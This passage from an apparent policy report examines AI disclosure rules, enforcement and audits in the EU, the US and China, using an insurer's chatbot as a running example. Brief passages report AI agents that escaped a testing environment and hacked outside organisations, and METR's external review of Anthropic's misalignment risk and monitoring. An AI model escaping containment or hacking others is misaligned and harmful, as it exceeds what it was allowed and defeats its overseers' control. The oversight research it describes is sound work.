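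The marking duty raises fewer doubts about who is responsible, but it serves a different purpose, which is to let people later trace material to an AI system. Providers must put signals that software can detect into synthetic text, images, audio and video. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance, and more than 180 organisations were on the first list of signatories. The code covers marking and the labelling of deepfakes and public-interest texts, but not the chatbot notice, so an insurer can't treat a supplier's signature as evidence that its chatbot gives that notice properly.

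### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had no power to punish anyone during the first year of the new rules. It gained several enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how they are meant to escalate. The Office can first demand documents. If these aren't enough, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. It can then order the developer to fix a problem or, in the worst case, withdraw the model from the market. A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

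The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with the AI Office as "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. There is a reasonable case for this approach, because developers know far more about their models than officials do, and a company that fears a fine may volunteer less. But dialogue had limits in the year before the formal powers took effect. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an AI Office official complained that some larger developers hesitated to share information, including the dataset summary that the law already required them to provide.

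The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, found the Office's earlier approach very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their paperwork ready.

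Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had published no training summary. A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request and then a fine. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wouldn't name the developers that had received the safety questions.

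In October the Commission was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). They seem to disagree because the models had escaped from a testing environment, and the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market. If the exclusion applies, the disclosure rules would not cover even the most serious incident so far.

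Requests and an investigation are still far from a penalty, which is not unusual for the Commission. When its powers over large online platforms began in 2023, it opened formal proceedings within months but issued no fines in those early cases during the first year, according to Christoph. The procedural rules for AI cases are also unfinished. Under a draft, each of six investigative steps could restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Companies would see the case file only through outside advisers.

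Staffing is a further constraint. The AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph considers the Office seriously understaffed and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that supervision of general-purpose models alone should have at least 160 staff by 2030.

None of this activity covers the insurer's chatbot. The AI Office supervises a chatbot if the same company or corporate group makes both the chatbot and its model, or if it is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The software company rents its model from someone else, so a national authority supervises this chatbot. The policyholder has a right to complain to that authority, but how much this helps her depends on where she lives, because member states have been slow to prepare. The European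 Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges delays in setting up national governance, and in August the Commission was still reminding governments to designate authorities properly and give them enough resources.

### What the EU postponed

That regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act a few days before many of the Act's rules were due to apply. It mainly delayed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The official reason is that the technical standards and national bodies companies needed to comply were late. Without the delay, companies would have had duties without knowing how to show they had met them,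 so it isn't simply a concession to industry.

But it postpones the part of the Act that comes closest to requiring evidence of reliability. Providers of high-risk systems will have to tell deployers how accurate the system is, how they measured its accuracy and under what circumstances it may fail. A buyer could use this information to compare two products, or at least to ask why one supplier tested on easier cases.

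Even without the delay, the high-risk rules would not help a home insurer whose chatbot explains its policies. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not this kind of chatbot. The insurer can still demand accuracy figures in its contract, though a small insurer may have little bargaining power with a popular supplier.

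Consumer law partly fills the gaps in the AI Act. According to the guidelines, EU rules on unfair commercial practices already prohibit misleading statements about a service's main characteristics, whether or not AI produced them. The guidelines add that AI may itself be a characteristic that a trader has to disclose before a customer signs a contract, such as a subscription to a virtual coach. These rules apply regardless of the AI Act's thresholds, but they don't require suppliers to publish error rates.

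### American state laws

The United States has no general federal disclosure law for language model services, so states have written their own. The main ones cover the largest models, training data or particular uses.

| Law | Who must disclose, and to whom | What | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the public | A report with each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
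| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency office | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Same |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI, to the public | A summary of the training datasets | Since 1 January 2026 | None of its own |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots, to users | That the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person could be misled | Since 1 January 2026 | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
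| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the public and the state | A safety framework, and incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployers, to people affected by certain decisions | The use of automated technology, and an explanation after an unfavourable decision | From 1 January 2027 | $20,000 per violation |

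SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates. In its framework, a large developer must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an incident creates an immediate danger to life, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

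SB 53's most useful feature may be that it makes voluntary promises enforceable. California can fine a large developer for violating its own published framework or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But the developer writes the framework, and the law doesn't set a minimum level of safety that every framework must meet, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments to keep.

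New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to be closer to California's, which it did in spring 2026. For a company that already complies in California, the main remaining differences are a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and oversight by a dedicated office inside New York's financial regulator.

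AB 2013 has no size threshold, so it also applies to smaller developers. It covers generative systems that developers have released or substantially modified since 2022 and offer to Californians. The law requires a summary that describes, among other things, where the datasets came from, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The summary only has to be "high-level", and the law doesn't define how much detail that means. The law also contains no penalty, so enforcement would probably have to rely on California's unfair competition law. The AI company xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to speak and takes their trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

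California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, addresses a different danger, that lonely or young users will come to rely on a chatbot as a friend. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user every three hours that it is AI and suggest a break. Operators must also publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't apply to the insurer's chatbot.

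An older Californian law, in force since 2019, bans using a bot to sell something or influence a vote while intentionally misleading people about its artificial identity. A chatbot that answers a question about an existing policy isn't obviously selling anything. So if the policyholder lived in California, the insurer might not have to tell her under either law that she was talking to a chatbot, whereas in the EU it would have to.

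In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess their impact. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026 and then replaced it with a narrower one that relies mainly on notices. From January 2027, a deployer that uses automated technology to materially influence a decision about matters such as jobs, housing or credit must tell the person concerned. If the decision is unfavourable, the deployer has 30 days to explain the technology's role, and the person can ask for a human review where feasible. The new law drops the duty to look for problems in advance but still lets people question individual decisions. A chatbot that only explains a policy does not make a decision of this kind, even if someone relies on its answer.

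The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on such regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply with these laws unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. However, a company that expects the laws to disappear may invest less in complying.

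### China's labels and filings

Under Chinese rules from 2022 and 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The filing is due within ten working days of launch. Regulators interpret "capable of influencing public opinion" broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, publishes lists of the services that have completed the process.

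Since September 2025, providers have also had to give AI-generated content an explicit label that people can see or hear and an implicit label in the file's metadata. A user can ask for content without the explicit label, but the provider must then make clear that the user is responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months. Existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data protection, set the penalties.

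Chinese rules, unlike EU and US rules, require an application built on someone else's model to display that model's name and filing number, either prominently or on its product page. Under such a rule, the policyholder in the insurance example could see whose model had answered her, and the insurer could find out without depending on the software company. This information costs companies little to provide and would help anyone trying to connect similar errors in different products.

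The filing number is weak evidence of quality, though, because the security assessment deals largely with content that the state considers illegal or politically harmful. A chatbot can pass it and still make factual errors, such as confusing 30 days with 60. The system also gives the state a great deal of control over what models may output, but other countries could copy the display of model names without the approval process.

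### Who and what the rules leave out

Size thresholds exclude most companies that sell language model services. The software company in the example has never trained a large model, so SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's duties for model developers don't apply to it. The thresholds make sense for catastrophic risks, because only a few companies train models powerful enough to cause them. They work less well for ordinary errors. The harm from a wrong answer about insurance depends on how many people ask and what they do next, and a small model with a badly maintained database can do as much damage as a large one.

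The most informative documents tend to be confidential. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets in the files they receive. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their public reports, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy and security allow. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

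Some secrecy is necessary. A detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers more than customers, and companies may report incidents more honestly if rivals can't read the reports. A regulator that reads the full file can also serve as the kind of forum Bovens has in mind, even when the public can't see it. But the public then has to trust the regulator to ask good questions. When the Commission doesn't name the companies that received its safety questions, an insurer choosing between two models can't tell which developer had to answer them.

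A developer has to keep its documentation for business customers up to date, but no rule described here requires the software company to warn an ordinary deployer that it has switched to another model. If the insurer wants that warning, it has to require it in its contract.

Finally, the notices show that a company is using AI but not how well the AI works. The AI Act's drafters wanted the chatbot notice to help people judge how far to trust an answer and avoid relying on it too much. Yet a chatbot that is wrong once in ten thousand answers can carry the same notice as one that is wrong once in ten. Even if the policyholder had read and understood the notice, she could not have known that her question about an empty house was one the chatbot often got wrong.

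## What certificates and outside audits check

The AI notice on the insurer's chatbot gives no information about the chatbot's error rate, so the insurer might want evidence from someone outside the software company. The software company could offer a certificate, a test report or an auditor's letter. These look similar on a website, but the people who wrote them may have examined quite different things.

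Some outside assessors examine a company's management process, for instance whether anyone tests an insurer's chatbot after the policy booklet changes. Others examine how a model or chatbot behaves, perhaps by asking it several hundred questions about insuring empty houses and marking the answers. Assessors can also check whether the evidence supports a company's claim, such as "99 per cent accurate on questions about cover".

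A company can pass one of these checks and fail another. The software company might follow its testing procedure but use questions that are too easy. Its chatbot might do well this month even though nobody is responsible for maintaining its performance. The 99 per cent figure might be accurate, but only for car insurance.

### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. Organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI can apply it, so the developer, the software company and the insurer could each seek a certificate.

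When the software company applies for a certificate, it first defines the scope, which is the part of its business that the certificate will cover and can be narrow. When Amazon's cloud business announced its certificate in November 2024, the scope was four services, including Bedrock, through which customers rent language models. An insurer whose supplier has a certificate should still check that the scope includes the insurer's chatbot.

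The company then assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society, and chooses controls to address them. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups, covering matters such as data quality, testing, event logs, information for users and relations with suppliers. The company doesn't have to adopt all of them, but it records its choices in a "statement of applicability" and explains why it left out any control. Before the outside audit, it also has to audit itself and have its managers review the results.

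A company that wants to be certified to an ISO standard picks and pays a certification body to do the audit, because ISO doesn't issue certificates itself. A national accreditation body can vouch for the certification body's competence and impartiality, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what the certification body's auditors need to know about AI. Some certification bodies aren't accredited, and a buyer can check whether one is.

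The audit has two stages. The auditors first read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for the second stage. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. If the auditors find a serious failing, the company has to correct it before it gets the certificate.

The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers part of the management system, and do a fuller review before renewing the certificate. The audit report goes to the company, which doesn't have to publish it. A buyer normally sees only the certificate and its scope, but can ask for the statement of applicability.

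### Why a certified company can run an unreliable chatbot

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate. The software company has to set its own objectives, monitor whether it meets them and act when it doesn't. If it meets an objective of exactly 95 per cent accuracy, an insurer using its software for 50,000 chats a year would still give about 2,500 wrong answers.

The auditors also check that testing took place, but they don't normally repeat it. Suppose the software company's procedure is to ask the chatbot 200 questions whenever a booklet changes. The records show that an employee did this in March, marked the answers and signed the form, but none of the questions was about a long trip abroad. The company deserves its certificate, even though the chatbot still wrongly tells the policyholder that her empty house is covered for 60 days.

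*LAAF* points out that models, prompts and documents keep changing, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. Annual surveillance visits are too infrequent to track these changes. With 60 days' notice from a developer, the software company could move to a new model and stop using it between two visits. The auditors could check only whether the company had a procedure for such changes and had followed it.

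After the burst pipe, a company with a working management system should record the complaint, look for the cause, correct it and check that the correction worked. A resolution rate doesn't measure this work, and a bonus on that rate discourages it, so a certificate still gives the insurer some evidence about the part of the job it can't easily measure. That evidence is weaker than it looks if the company has learned to produce forms for auditors, the box-ticking that Mökander and colleagues warned about. A buyer could test this by asking for two or three real complaints, with the names removed, and following what happened to each.

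### A framework without a certificate

Suppliers also like to mention the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It groups its recommendations under four functions: "govern" (policies and responsibilities), "map" (the setting in which a system will work and the people it could affect), "measure" (testing and monitoring) and "manage" (deciding which risks to deal with first and how). A supplement from July 2024 applies the framework to generative AI and lists 12 risks. One is "confabulation", NIST's word for false content that a system presents with confidence, and the 60-day answer would be an example.

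NIST's framework has no pass mark, and NIST doesn't certify companies that use it. An auditor can check whether a company meets the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, whereas the NIST framework describes outcomes a company can choose from. A supplier that says it "aligns with NIST" may have picked the easiest parts and judged its own work. The insurer would learn more by asking which parts the supplier used for this chatbot and what it found.

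NIST's framework may matter more as a source for other rules. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that helped lawmakers with some of these bills, calls it the only generally recognised framework for AI risk in its overview *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. That overlooks ISO/IEC 42001, but the group is probably right that state lawmakers treat NIST's work as a baseline. NIST is now updating the framework.

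### Who picks the auditor and who reads the report

Three US states passed laws on AI audits in 2026, but only Illinois requires audits. The White House also reached a voluntary agreement with six companies.

| Rule | Who picks and pays the auditor | Access the auditor is sure of | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days |
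| California AB 1405 | Left open, and the audited company may pay | None | Details about the auditor, but no audit reports |
| California SB 813 | A company that volunteers, which may pay market rates | None | The criteria for state-designated auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | None | No audit reports, because the law only orders a study |
| White House accord | The company | None in the published commitments | No reports under the published commitments |

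#### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's SB 53. Every developer above the computing threshold has duties such as reporting serious incidents, but only those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first crosses both thresholds, whichever is later.

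The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits this audit to compliance with one section. That section requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check it, except where the developer's own framework deals with incidents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as one of compliance with the Act's obligations.

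The audit mainly checks the developer's process. If the framework promises to test before each release whether the model would help with biological weapons, the auditor must check that the developer ran the test, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat it. The audit also covers some of the developer's claims, because the same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't cover everyday reliability, so a developer could pass even if its model regularly misreads insurance booklets.

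Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer chooses the auditor again each year, and the Act doesn't stop it from replacing one who was too critical, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The Transparency Coalition expects reputation to keep auditors honest, as in financial accounting, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen approved those accounts despite having a great deal of reputation to lose, so the example also supports the view that reputation isn't enough.

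The law's strong point is the access it gives the auditor, who can see everything reasonably necessary, including the full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits could slow a long investigation, but the Act leaves the developer little room to refuse a relevant document outright.

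The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the method, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report and a summary. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details on much the same terms as SB 53 allows.

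The state may see no more of the report than the public does. The developer sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the emergency management agency, and if they ask for access, the Act again allows redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted reports that the regulators hold from public records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected them to hold some, but the Act gives them no clear way to get them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. Private individuals can't sue under the Act.

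#### California and Virginia

Two California laws from September 2026 set rules for people who audit AI but do not require any company to hire them.

Under the first, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 must already be registered with the state. A covered audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. This definition would probably exclude certification audits that check only ISO/IEC 42001 and research that tests how often a chatbot is wrong.

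Registered auditors can't audit their own work or take on a company if a financial or business relationship would be likely to impair their independence. An employee who was responsible for a system can't audit it for 12 months after leaving the company. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company only while they are auditing it, so they can apply as soon as the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking a job there for a year after the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence instead.

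AB 1405 gives auditors no right to see anything, but each report must list the matters the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. The audited company is the only party the auditor must give the report to. The insurer could look up an auditor's registration number, qualifications and methods on the state's website, but not the results of any audit. It could also report misconduct there, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem.

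The second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, so they could examine a model's behaviour as well as a company's paperwork. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on the criteria. Designated organisations will have to report each year on their methods and funding, but will not have to report how particular companies did.

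Companies may have a legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the company was audited under a standard the agency has identified, although the audit doesn't settle the case. This is a sensible compromise as long as courts check what the audit covered. For example, an audit of the software company's defences against hackers would give a judge no information about the 60 days.

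From January 2028, Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". California will only just have finished its criteria by then, and its register will not become compulsory until a year later. The first Illinois auditors will therefore have to borrow from financial auditing and work out much of the rest themselves.

Virginia has not gone as far. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directed that commission to study whether a framework for such organisations would be feasible, and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission had to consider licensing only if it recommended a framework. The study's scope is broader than in Illinois because it includes applications as well as models, and ordinary injury and property damage as well as catastrophes. A law with that scope might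 cover property damage caused by a chatbot's bad advice about turning off the water.

#### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in late September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord had no dates until December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates.

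By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. No deadline requires the auditors to finish any work, so a company could keep all its commitments and still have no audit findings a year after hiring an auditor.

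The commitments also let the company decide what the auditor examines. "Monitor model safety" could mean testing the model or reading meeting minutes. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. That would affect Illinois too. The state can let developers comply with a federal rule instead of its own if the federal rule requires equivalent audits and incident reports, but a voluntary accord probably doesn't qualify.

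### What outside reviewers have found

Two developers have given outside evaluators access without a law that requires it. Anthropic gives six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

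METR's position at Anthropic looks stronger because someone with an employee's access can follow an unexpected lead, while an assessor with an agreed scope may have to negotiate first. A right to redact "confidential information" could also cover much more than a right to make "narrow" redactions, though a lot depends on how each company uses its power. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of involving four organisations, which are less likely to share a blind spot than six colleagues are. METR works with both companies, which suggests that few organisations can do this work.

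Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The METR staff have similar daily access but not the same authority. A bank can't send its examiners away, and their regulator can order it to make changes. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and it can penalize Anthropic mainly through publicity.

Anthropic stated in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning their pursuit of aims their developer didn't intend, was low. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and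 was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review agreed that the risk was low but gave a different reason. A reader who saw only "low risk" might have assumed that the safeguards worked and would keep working. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, the rating can't be relied on as they improve, and each more capable model needs a new assessment.

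METR's review also covered examples that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of the report. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even when secrecy is justified, an outsider with access can tell readers whether redactions make a company look better or worse without publishing the redacted material.

Redactions were a bigger problem for readers in METR's next assessment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That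 may be a good reason, but it means readers have to rely largely on METR's word for the estimate instead of Anthropic's.

These reviews concern the most serious risks at a single developer. METR did not check whether Claude reads insurance booklets correctly, so neither a good nor a bad verdict is evidence about the insurer's own chatbot.

### A precedent from hiring tools

Illinois's audits haven't started, but New York City has required a different kind of algorithm audit since July 2023. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. The law isn't specifically about language models, and its audits test only for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. It is useful here because it requires both an outside audit and publication of the results, and because researchers and state auditors have examined how it worked in practice.

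An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer has to post a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool. The audit compares selection rates. If a tool puts forward 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination. The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool finds good employees, and a program that chose candidates at random would score close to 1.

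For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13, less than 5 per cent in each case.

The study can't show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law, because the law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer whose recruiters give the score no more weight than the CV can conclude that it doesn't need an audit. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding its results, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

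Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. The tools may treat groups about equally, but employers with embarrassing results also had good reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't apply to them. Buyers who read published audits of any kind should consider that unfavorable ones may not have been published.

The city did little to find out which explanation was right. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025) found that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32. The department relied heavily on complaints and had received two in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test questions about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls went to the wrong place. Most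 applicants also have no way of knowing that a tool rejected them, so even a helpline that routed every call correctly would have received few calls.

Illinois avoids part of this problem. Its thresholds are numbers, which leave a large developer less room for argument than New York's phrase "substantially assist". From January 2027, those developers must also file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can then check which listed developers have no published audit. A rule for the thousands of companies that sell or deploy chatbots would have the same problem as New York's unless it came with a similar list.

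### The records an auditor needs

An auditor who arrives after the burst pipe needs to know which model and instructions were in use on the day the policyholder asked her question, but many companies couldn't provide that information. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. The bank's investigators have to piece together the model version, instructions and approvals from configuration files, software logs and old emails.

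They propose an audit trail, a single record in order of time that combines technical events with human decisions. Most engineering logs would show that a new version went live at 14:05. The trail would also show who approved it, on what evidence and with what conditions, and whether anyone had waived a normal safeguard. Applied to the insurance example, it would contain roughly the following:

| Stage | What the trail records | What the auditor could find out |
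|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model | Supplier, version, terms of use, known limits, person responsible | Whose model answered, and whether it was meant for this kind of work |
| Adapting and testing | Versions of the system prompt and document database, test questions and results, sign-off | Whether anyone had tested questions about empty houses |
| Launch and changes | What ran when, with which settings, and who could change it | Which booklet the search program was using that day |
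| Operation | Checks, complaints, incidents, repairs | Whether other customers had already reported the 60 days |

The record has to be hard to alter, since the people who keep it may have a reason to change it. Ojewale and colleagues use a chain of hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different code. The program calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. Suppose entry 40 records that the software company loaded the new booklet on 3 May, and an employee later changes the date to 3 April. The hash of entry 40 no longer matches the one on file. If the employee replaces that hash too, the hash of entry 41 no longer matches, and so on to the last entry. An auditor can find the mismatch by recalculating the hashes.

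A simple hash chain does not stop someone who controls the whole file from altering it undetected. That person could change the date and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last ten entries. To guard against this, the paper suggests that stronger versions regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a timestamping service. The insurer could fill this role by having the software company email it the latest hash every night.

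The trail also has to include records from more than one company, because the developer holds records that the software company doesn't. Few developers would hand over their logs, but they could publish a signed reference to a log entry with a few harmless details, such as the model version and the hash of a file. An auditor could then confirm that both companies' records refer to the same model without reading anything secret. Developers would have to agree on a common format, and the proposal gives them no particular reason to do so, though a contract or a law might.

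Ojewale and colleagues have built a small open-source program to show that the idea works in common software. They apply it to invented cases, so its value in a real dispute is still untested. They note that a trail shows the order of events, not their causes. If the wrong answers began the day after a new model went live, the model is a likely cause, but an auditor would still have to test both versions with the same question. A trail also omits any decision that nobody recorded.

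Customers tell an insurer's chatbot about their illnesses and when their houses will be empty, so there are good privacy reasons not to copy every conversation into a file that auditors can read. The program therefore stores hashes of questions and answers by default, with the option of a short extract. An auditor could use a hash to confirm that a saved copy of the policyholder's chat was genuine, but could not recover the chat from the hash if nobody had kept a copy.

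## What companies publish and how their live services behave

With a good audit trail, the insurer could look up which model answered the policyholder. Most buyers have no auditor or audit trail, but they can read what a developer publishes about its model, ask the live service questions and study the answers. On a larger scale, some researchers score companies' public documents, and others run black-box tests, which use only a service's inputs and outputs.

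### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The best-known score of this kind is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. "Foundation model" means roughly what EU law calls a general-purpose AI model. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 what happens once people use it. For example, a company can earn a point by publishing a log of changes to its model or disclosing a default system prompt.

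The team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports covering all 100 indicators, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents, partly with an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Each company then had a week to object or add information, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. A company that does not reply to the researchers may therefore score lower than its openness deserves.

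The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14, for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, to 95 for IBM. They also varied a great deal by topic:

| Topic | Average share of available points, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% |
| How much and for what people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and water used in training | 26% |
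| Risks and risk testing | 32% |
| Capabilities and capability testing | 40% |
| Release and later changes | 69% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Safeguards for those who build on the model | 75% |

Companies disclose most about what customers may do, less about test results, and least about what went into the model. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their model's capabilities, but only two published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. None reported how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

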